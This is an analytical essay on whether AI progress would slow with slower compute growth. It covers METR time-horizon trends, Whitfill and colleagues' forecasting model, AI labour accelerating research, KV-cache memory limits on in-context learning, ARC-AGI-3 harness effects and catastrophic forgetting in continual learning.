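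Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho notes that many of them assume algorithms improve threefold a year. If the true rate is closer to tenfold, past research effort achieved more than those estimates assume, and r should be higher. But he thinks a second correction works against the first. In the models, progress comes from research effort, sometimes together with compute for experiments. As far as he knows, none of them includes gains from larger training runs. If much of the past gain came that way, adding researchers while training compute stays fixed would achieve less than the models predict. On balance, Ho finds an explosion less likely than he did before, though he still gives about a 15% chance that algorithms could improve 100,000-fold in a year.

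Those who expect more from labour point mostly to data. Greenblatt, whom the Dwarkesh Podcast essay cites, observed that many past improvements in training text are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying one collection after another. Automated researchers might also build better tasks for RL. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of suitable data would slow such a process without stopping it. The data argument is a reasonable answer to the worry about large runs, since better text helps small models too. It answers the need for experiments less well, because testing each new collection means training another model.

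So far, AI systems have made only modest contributions to the speedrun. By April 2026, four records credited an AI agent along with a person. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep and says they look much like recent human entries. One agent found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a mistake that people had missed for months. Nobody has published how much compute the agents used or how many attempts failed, so the records can't show how much compute a given amount of labour saves. Ho suggests testing this more directly by restricting researchers' compute and seeing how much their progress slows.

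## Whether AI progress would slow if computing power grew more slowly

Until researchers run such a test, past trends give the best estimate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) conclude that the growth rate of AI time horizons would fall in proportion to the growth rate of compute, so halving one would halve the other. Whitfill is the researcher who objected to the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, and Becker works at METR, which introduced the time horizon.

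METR has people and models attempt the same software tasks. The length of task that the best models complete half the time, called their 50% time horizon, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

### From compute to time horizons

The derivation starts by treating the horizon as a function of training:

Y = F(A · C)

Y is the time horizon and C the compute used in training. A is the quality of the algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on compute, so that doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The researchers make almost no assumptions about the function F. Taking growth rates on both sides gives

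growth of Y = γ · (growth of A + growth of C)

These are logarithmic growth rates, so a fivefold rise in a year counts as ln 5, or about 1.61. The horizon rises by γ% when A · C rises by 1%.

For algorithms, Whitfill and colleagues borrow a formula that economists use for the growth of ideas:

growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If A grows too quickly, the bottom of the fraction outpaces the top and progress slows. If A grows too slowly, progress speeds up. Growth therefore settles at

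growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

At the recent pace of compute growth, half of any deviation from this rate disappears within months. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the equations combine into

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been roughly constant over that period. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth is proportional to g. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about 0.95 and γ is about 0.454, so a tenfold rise in A · C makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

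The table starts from a seven-month doubling time and fivefold yearly growth in compute. The last column shows the results if algorithms instead improve threefold a year regardless of compute growth, as the 2024 estimate by Ho and others might suggest.

| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time if algorithms depend on compute | Doubling time if algorithms improve threefold a year regardless |
|---|---|---|
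| 5× (recent pace of the largest runs) | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3.6× (once runs stop getting longer) | 9 months | 8 months |
| 2.5× | 12 months | 9 months |
| 1.49× (better chips, constant budget) | 28 months | 13 months |

For AI systems to go from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks (about 167 working hours), the length of task they can do must double a little over seven times. That would take about 4 years at the recent pace. With computing power growing only through better chips, it would take about 17 years if algorithmic progress depends on computing power and about 8 if it doesn't.

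These numbers also depend on which measure of compute is matched to the doubling time. Whitfill and colleagues use a company's total research compute, which includes experiments as well as training runs. At OpenAI, this total grew at almost the same rate as the horizon between 2018 and 2025. The horizon's seven-month doubling time is equivalent to about 3.3-fold growth a year. If compute growth fell from 3.3-fold a year to what better chips alone provide, the doubling time would lengthen to about 21 months.

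Existing abilities would keep getting cheaper even if spending stalled. Genewein and colleagues multiply a 1.5-fold yearly gain from chips by a threefold gain from more efficient ways of running models, and round the result down to fourfold. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of compute today would need about $250,000 of compute in six years. They assume that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate. If efficiency followed the Whitfill formula instead, the combined gain would be about 2.2-fold a year, and the task would cost around $9 million.

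### The assumption about labour

In the basic version of the model, a company that hired ten times as many researchers but bought no more chips would not find better algorithms any faster. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion, and that the model holds only while compute, rather than human or AI labour, limits research. There is some reason to think that compute did limit research. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving customers.

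In another version of the calculation, researchers and compute both contribute to new algorithms. With estimates for OpenAI, where labour had about two thirds of the weight and staff grew 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff grew much more slowly than compute. If AI systems made total research labour grow tenfold a year, the same formula implies that halving compute growth from fivefold a year would cut the horizon's growth by only about 30%.

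### A test on two model families

If the horizon is a power of A · C, then plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ mainly in size. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran METR's tasks directly on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does.

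Each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, but all 30 data points shared one slope. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (R²). The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, which makes the larger ones use compute less efficiently. The researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that would have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla law. This raised the share explained to 94.9%.

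Some flattening remained. A curve that allowed γ to fall as compute grows fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972, and under this curve a slowdown in compute growth slows progress more. The researchers call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families. It also tests only the link from training compute to the horizon, not whether algorithms depend on experimental compute, which accounts for about half of the predicted effect.

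### The forecast, and OpenAI's changing plans

Whitfill and colleagues turned the formula into dates using OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth after 2030 stays at the 2029–2030 rate, and that chips keep improving as they did between 2018 and 2025.

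With the slowdown in compute growth, models would first complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. One-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by only two years, or by seven if γ falls as compute grows.

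OpenAI's plans for spending on computing have changed a lot. In early September 2025, Fortune (2025) cited a figure of more than $150 billion for 2025 through 2030. The report behind the forecast, published later that month, gave $350 billion in its headline. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* reported that the company told investors in February 2026 that the total could approach $600 billion, a few months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of $1.4 trillion in commitments. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported another increase. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) found a figure of $856 billion in a presentation from the same month.

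Higher total spending shortens the forecast delay only modestly, because the delay comes mostly from the growth rate. If OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much every year as in the old projection, its compute would be about seven months ahead of the old path while growing fivefold a year, and about a year ahead once growth slowed to 2.5-fold. That would remove perhaps a quarter of the four-year delay for one-month tasks. If most of the extra money were spent in 2029 and 2030, growth would stay high for longer and the delay would shrink more. Some of the money will also go to serving customers rather than to research compute.

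OpenAI may not spend that much. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), the plan relies on revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March will run out by 2028. Yang Liang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, cites an analyst at the research firm Bernstein who added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got $614 billion by 2030. That total assumes every contract runs on schedule, so construction delays or cancellations would reduce it. The analyst expects yearly spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031.

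### Faster progress on the same compute trend

The formula has not predicted the past two years well. When METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, about three months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives four months. By the formula, compute would have had to grow 17-fold a year to shorten the doubling time from seven months to four, and about 47-fold a year to shorten it to 89 days. The compute in the largest training runs kept growing only about fivefold a year.

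A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), also shows faster progress. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

The 6 partly reflects progress after September 2024. It comes from a line Epoch AI fitted to 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and those released after OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 were no longer the best available. Epoch AI fitted the other line to 13 reasoning models that set records when they came out, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In September 2024 the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line, about nine months of progress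 at the older rate, so reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that frontier models' scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year after. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, a smaller change than METR's own numbers suggest. If progress did speed up in April 2024, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, because the first ones came out five months later. But the early scores are uncertain, especially those from before 2023.

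GPT-5 is the clearest single case. OpenAI had usually given each new generation about 100 times the training compute of the last. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5 had gained 11 points over GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in almost two years, and GPT-5 gained another 12 points five months later.

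Epoch AI found that most of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Had training compute grown fivefold a year, it would have reached about 56 times GPT-4's level by the end of that period. The fivefold trend follows the largest training runs, which have often not produced the best models.

### Whether hidden compute explains the gap

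The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because a final training run is only part of the compute that goes into a model. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reinforcement learning then let them use more compute for post-training with good results. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques achieved the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a developer could cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million while keeping post-training at $2 million.

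One estimate was that this kind of post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, but from so low a base that it added little to total compute. The Whitfill formula counts all training compute equally, so a shift towards a more productive use of it would look like a sudden improvement in algorithms. Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to last not much more than a year after September 2025, and Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027. If the gains that need little compute run out, progress may again follow total compute more closely.

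Experimental compute is a weaker explanation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including both experiments and training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Since compute per dollar grows about 1.49-fold a year, the 2025 spending bought about 2.7 times as much compute. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. But for the horizon to double every seven months, compute would have to grow 3.3-fold a year. With 2.7-fold growth, the formula implies that the horizon should have doubled only about every eight months in 2025. The dollar figures are projections from press reports, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over several years.

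The formula also leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs, which rose sharply with reasoning models. Counting it would narrow the gap between growth in compute and growth in abilities.

### Whether the benchmarks overstate progress

Equal growth in time horizon doesn't always mean equal growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length added almost no difficulty. A model that moves from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

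This matters because leading models crossed that easy stretch at about the time the apparent acceleration began. By METR's January figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. Fithian's curve can't explain the fast growth since then, because difficulty rises with length again beyond 30 minutes.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times, and it moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The trend could still change if METR recruited stronger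 people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. The analysis could not check for this without more data.

METR's January suite also contained few tasks that the newest models failed, and METR (2026) warned in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of statistical method. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on that suite.

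It is harder to judge how far the gains extend beyond tasks that a program can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. Progress accelerated on the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests, which all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it followed a single straight line, but it covers only about a year of models from before progress on the other three accelerated, so it could have missed a modest speed-up.

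On 20 November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially. Models did worse where the work needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

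In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice because they favour well-defined tasks with a clear pass or fail. He reports that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. However, the best evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic, which has published less detail, and Naam uses little of its data.

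### Evidence that AI labour is speeding up research

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

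If METR is right, the central assumption of Whitfill and colleagues no longer holds for Anthropic, because extra labour is speeding up progress without extra growth in compute. Their formula that includes labour is hard to reconcile with this, since with OpenAI's values, research labour would have to grow about 50-fold a year to make progress 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's staff estimated in October that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. The formula also describes steady growth, and a sudden burst of labour would have a larger effect at first. Even so, either labour matters more than those values suggest or the index overstates the gain.

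The size of the gain is open to doubt. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and METR thinks that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. METR puts the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The evidence also comes partly from models that only Anthropic has. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

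METR looked for anything that might slow Anthropic down in the next 12 months and found no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data. According to Infobae, METR changed its mind about these possible obstacles several times during the investigation and has little confidence in its conclusion.

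## Learning within a session, and the limit set by memory

The trends in the last section compare successive models, so they mostly reflect gains from training. In-context learning happens within a single model, often from a handful of examples. Hardware limits this kind of learning too, but mainly through the size and speed of a chip's memory.

### How a model learns from its context

For each token in the context, every layer of a Transformer computes a *key*, a list of numbers that later tokens use to find it, and a *value*, the information they take from it. When the model works on a new token, it computes a *query* q, compares it with the key k of each earlier token, and mixes the values v according to how well the keys match:

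share of token i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

result = Σᵢ (share of token i) · vᵢ

Here d is the length of a key. Software stores the keys and values in a *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

If a user tells an assistant once to spell out the month in every date, the instruction enters the cache in full, and the next time the model writes a date, its query can match the keys for that instruction. A training step on the same sentence would move the weights only slightly. In-context learning still relies on pretraining, where the model learned what an instruction is. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on AI memory, suggests that a model in a session probably recombines ideas it already has and does not form new ones.

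Nothing carries over from the cache to the weights when the session ends. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares how much a model stores per token in context and in training. The KV cache of Meta's Llama 3 70B grows by 320 KB with every token. Its 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, hold 1.12 trillion bits, and Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens, or 0.075 bits per token. The cache therefore stores about 35 million times as much per token. This ratio measures storage, not learning, and much of the cache is probably redundant. But it helps explain why a model can use a detail that appears once in its context, when it might need many repetitions to learn the same detail in training.

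### What a long context costs

The 320 KB follows from the model's design. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made of 128 numbers that take up 2 bytes:

80 layers × (8 + 8) × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

A million tokens therefore need a cache of about 330 GB. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, so even four of them could not hold it. The weights take up another 140 GB, but all users can share one copy, whereas each user's context needs its own cache.

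The table applies the same arithmetic to longer records. The third and fourth rows use an example from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay arguing that long contexts and notes can substitute for changing the weights. In the example, an assistant does ten tasks a day and uses about 500,000 tokens on each.

| Record | Tokens | KV cache | 80 GB chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 300-page book | 128,000 | 42 GB | 1 |
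| About an hour of video | 1 million | 330 GB | 5 |
| One day of ten tasks | 5 million | 1.6 TB | 21 |
| Six months of such days (125 working days) | 625 million | 205 TB | 2,560 |

These are illustrations, because Llama 3 70B accepted only about 8,000 tokens at its release and newer designs often store less per token. Still, they show why nobody keeps a full record of six months on the job, the time Patel's human video editor takes to get to know a channel well.

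The chips also have to read the cache for each new token. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB a second from its memory, so five of them would take about 20 milliseconds to read 330 GB. That limits this user to about 50 tokens a second, even if the arithmetic took no time.

Faster arithmetic helps with neither problem. Progress on both depends on memory, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. If the memory on a chip doubles every four years, it would take about 13 years before the same number of chips could hold a context ten times as long.

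Context windows have grown much faster than that. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens in 2020, and today's windows of one to two million tokens are 500 to 1,000 times as long. Memory that doubles every four years grows less than threefold in six years, so most of the growth in context windows must have come from using more chips and from designs that need less memory per token.

### Ways to need less memory

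Llama 3 70B already uses one such design. Each layer computes 64 queries per token, and groups of eight queries share a key and a value. If every query had its own pair, the cache would be eight times as large. Developers can also store the cache in 8-bit numbers, which halves its size but may reduce accuracy.

In *sparse attention*, each new token draws on only some of the earlier ones. A version of Llama 3 70B that used only the last 4,096 tokens would never need more than 1.3 GB to store them, but it would lose everything earlier. Other forms of sparse attention select which earlier tokens to use. This saves calculation and reading time, but the software still has to store every token that the model might select.

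Compression shortens the text itself. One form is *compaction*, in which a tool such as Claude Code summarizes a long session, and it may reduce hours of work to a few thousand tokens. Context-Folding, a method described in the essay on AI memory, trains an agent to open a separate branch for each subtask and keep only a short summary of it, which cuts the active context it needs to about a tenth. Any summary can leave out something important, as Patel found.

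Notes stored outside the context reduce memory use further, since they take up memory only when the model looks them up. A reader's comment below *Prosaic Continual Learning* summarises an experiment with *recursive language models*, which store a long document outside the context, search it with code and call themselves on pieces of it. The models did better on long texts at about the same median cost with GPT-5, but took several times as long. Searching uses less memory and more calculation, and hardware for calculation has improved faster than memory.

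### A test of learning in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026 by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is the most direct test of learning within a session. An agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but it is not told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by playing. Later levels of a game combine the mechanics of earlier ones, so an agent that learned nothing on the first level will struggle on the third. According to *Schema* (2026), the benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for ARC Prize's own evaluations and 55 private ones for its competition.

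The benchmark's designers, in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), chose to measure learning by the number of actions an agent needs to solve a game on first contact. For the human baseline, about 500 members of the public played the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline for each level as the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the baseline is h and an agent needs a larger number a, then

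level score = (h / a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels count for more.

A typical person scores well below 100%, because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up on a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester's score at 48%.

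| Date in 2026 | Best model at the time | Score on semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |

The July record may understate what Claude Opus 5 can do. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a short testing window allowed a run at only one level of reasoning effort, below the highest.

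Better chips explain very little of this rise. At 49% annual growth, price-performance would have improved by about 19% between late March and early September. Ord found that scores on reasoning tests rise by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in the compute used for thinking, so 19% more compute would add about 2 points. The compute in the largest training runs would have doubled over the same months, which would add 4 or 5 points by Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning. His slopes come from other benchmarks, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for extra compute to explain a gain of 62 points.

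The squared formula exaggerates the early part of the rise. If an agent finished every level but always took the same multiple of the human number of actions, a score of 0.5% would mean it took 14 times as many actions as a human, 30.16% would mean 1.8 times as many, and 62.7% would mean 1.3 times as many. In practice, ARC Prize found that frontier models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people. Higher scores therefore mostly mean that models understand more games.

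The score also leaves out the cost of computation. GPT-6 Astra's run at 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $18 a game. A model can make up for scarce experience by reasoning longer about each move, and more computing power helps with that. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, which also cost less overall.

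### The same model with different software

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long sessions, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Its best adapter run, at a lower effort setting, reached 99.9%. Every run used the same weights. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

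TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with OpenAI's reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the Standard harness. Many launch reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and so credited the new model with a gain that was partly due to software.

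OpenAI had described the cause in July, after testing GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again before the next one. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra point the same way.

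Besides preserving memory, a harness can have a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far and plan moves inside it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games. The score is self-reported, and it is inflated because the researchers reran games that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. Still, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists other harnesses that reach 99% to 100% on the same games, one of them for $400. Public games are easier to prepare for, so the hidden games give better evidence that software matters.

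### Later results, and what the scores may miss

By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* showed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Scores still differ widely on the Standard harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, relays ARC Prize's December figures of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon, so which company appears to be ahead depends on the harness. Faisal also reports that an open-source system that can run offline won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, so a high score does not require the largest commercial models.

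Developers may have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize keeps most of its games hidden so that models cannot memorise them, but a model that has practised on thousands of puzzle games might recognise the mechanics and need fewer actions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check by Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles. On Witness, Claude Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor.

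Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this genre of game, although he cannot tell from his test what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results do not rule out a broader gain in reasoning. People also bring experience of games to the test, so some prior knowledge is unavoidable. But if Ning is right, part of what looks like fast learning in a session happened earlier, during training.

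ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of general intelligence, because the games are closed, have fixed rules and lack the complexity of the real world. The games are also short, and an agent never has to remember one weeks later, so even a perfect score is little evidence that it could learn a job over several months.

### Whether notes can replace changes to the weights

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that an assistant can learn a job without any change to its weights. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context and longer documentation that it can search later. In the paper's example, a model with a context window of one million tokens reserves half for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half lasts 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which takes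 over the notes and compresses them.

The essay presents its numbers as invented, and they are probably pessimistic, because most memories could point to a document. On Llama 3 70B, the full 500,000 tokens of memories would need about 164 GB of cache, which is expensive for one customer but possible. Amodei has described a similar approach on the Dwarkesh Podcast. According to the essay, a model gains only information this way, and greater intelligence would still come from the next generation of models.

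Patel disagrees, though he accepts that models learn efficiently in context. He doesn't think a model can acquire a skill by passing itself notes, and compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting one beginner try it, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to the next beginner. He also argues that a cache that keeps growing with experience cannot scale, and that people learn by compressing experience into general habits. Amodei himself has acknowledged that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when developers run it on longer ones.

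The memory arithmetic supports Patel against anyone who would keep the whole record of a job in context, but notes could still work. The example compresses 5 million tokens of daily work into 10,000, a 500-fold reduction, so the usefulness of the notes depends on what they leave out. They should preserve facts about a company, such as its preferred language or the location of a file, but a feel for what a particular client will like is much harder to write down.

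ARC-AGI-3 gives some evidence on both sides. Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, which shows that a model can describe an unfamiliar situation well. But it scored about 36 points lower when it kept only its notes than when it also kept its reasoning, so the notes left out much of what it had worked out. Claude Fable 5.2's higher score on the same harness fits the essay's prediction that models will get better at writing and using notes, though the model may simply be better at the games.

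The two positions differ less than they seem to about what happens next. Patel expects that by the end of 2027 a model may be able to hold a full week of work in its context, and that the developer will then distil what the model learned into its weights.

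## Learning from experience by changing the model's weights

If a developer distils a week of work into a model's weights, the model keeps what it learned after the session ends, and its memory of the job no longer grows each week. But those weights also hold everything else the model can do, so changing them risks damaging its existing abilities.

### How new learning overwrites old

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, according to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*. It happens because a neural network stores its abilities in overlapping sets of weights, and each training step lowers only the error on the new material, without protecting what the network learned before.

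The damage grows faster than the change in the weights. When training ends, the weights are near a low point of the old error, so a later change Δw raises that error by roughly

rise in old error ≈ ½ · Δwᵀ H Δw

Here H describes how sharply the old error curves upward around that point. A change twice as large does four times the damage.

This helps explain why training needs so many examples. A single example pushes the weights partly in a useful direction and partly in directions that reflect its own peculiarities. Suppose a developer instead takes 100 steps, each a hundredth of the size and on a different example. The useful parts add up to the same total as in one full step, but the parts that reflect peculiarities mostly cancel. The weights move about a tenth as far in those unhelpful directions, which does about a hundredth of the damage.

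Researchers call the trade-off between taking in new material and keeping the old the stability–plasticity dilemma. Frozen weights forget nothing and learn nothing, while weights that change freely learn the new task and lose the old ones. An early compromise was *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for changing the weights that old tasks depend on. In its best-known form, elastic weight consolidation, training minimises

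E_new + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

E_new is the error on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of weight i before the new training, Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method doesn't need the old data, but it tends to fail when new categories keep arriving and the model has to tell all of them apart.

*Replay*, which mixes some old examples into the new training data, is simpler and hard to beat. It has worked well for pretraining. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* cites experiments with models of up to 10 billion weights, in which replaying a small share of old text, with a suitable schedule for the step size, matched full retraining on all the text. In later work on web text collected over several years, replay used a half to a third of the compute that full retraining did. A developer that keeps all its data and has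 enough compute can therefore avoid most forgetting by training on everything again. Doing so for each user's corrections would take far too much compute, and storing users' data for replay raises privacy problems.

### How large the gap with people is

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives no derivation for Patel's figure that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people. A rough count of words gives a smaller gap. A person who heard or read 20,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 150 million words, or some 200 million tokens. Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times as many. The ratio would be a million only if the person learned from about 1,500 words a day.

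The ratio of 75,000 is a crude estimate. It may be too high, because the count leaves out what people learn from sight and touch, and because the model learned far more facts than any person knows. But the model also fails at some things that most adults can do, which suggests the ratio may be too low. The ratio is often lower for narrower skills. In the maths training by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen made 1.6 million attempts, about 300 times as many as a student who works through 5,000 problems before a competition.

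"A millionth" therefore looks too pessimistic by a factor of ten or more. Patel's practical conclusion still holds, because even a gap of a few hundredfold is too large for a model to learn a job by ordinary training on one person's work. He points out that products that do learn online, such as Cursor's code completion, learn one shared objective from an enormous number of requests.

### Training a model to match itself

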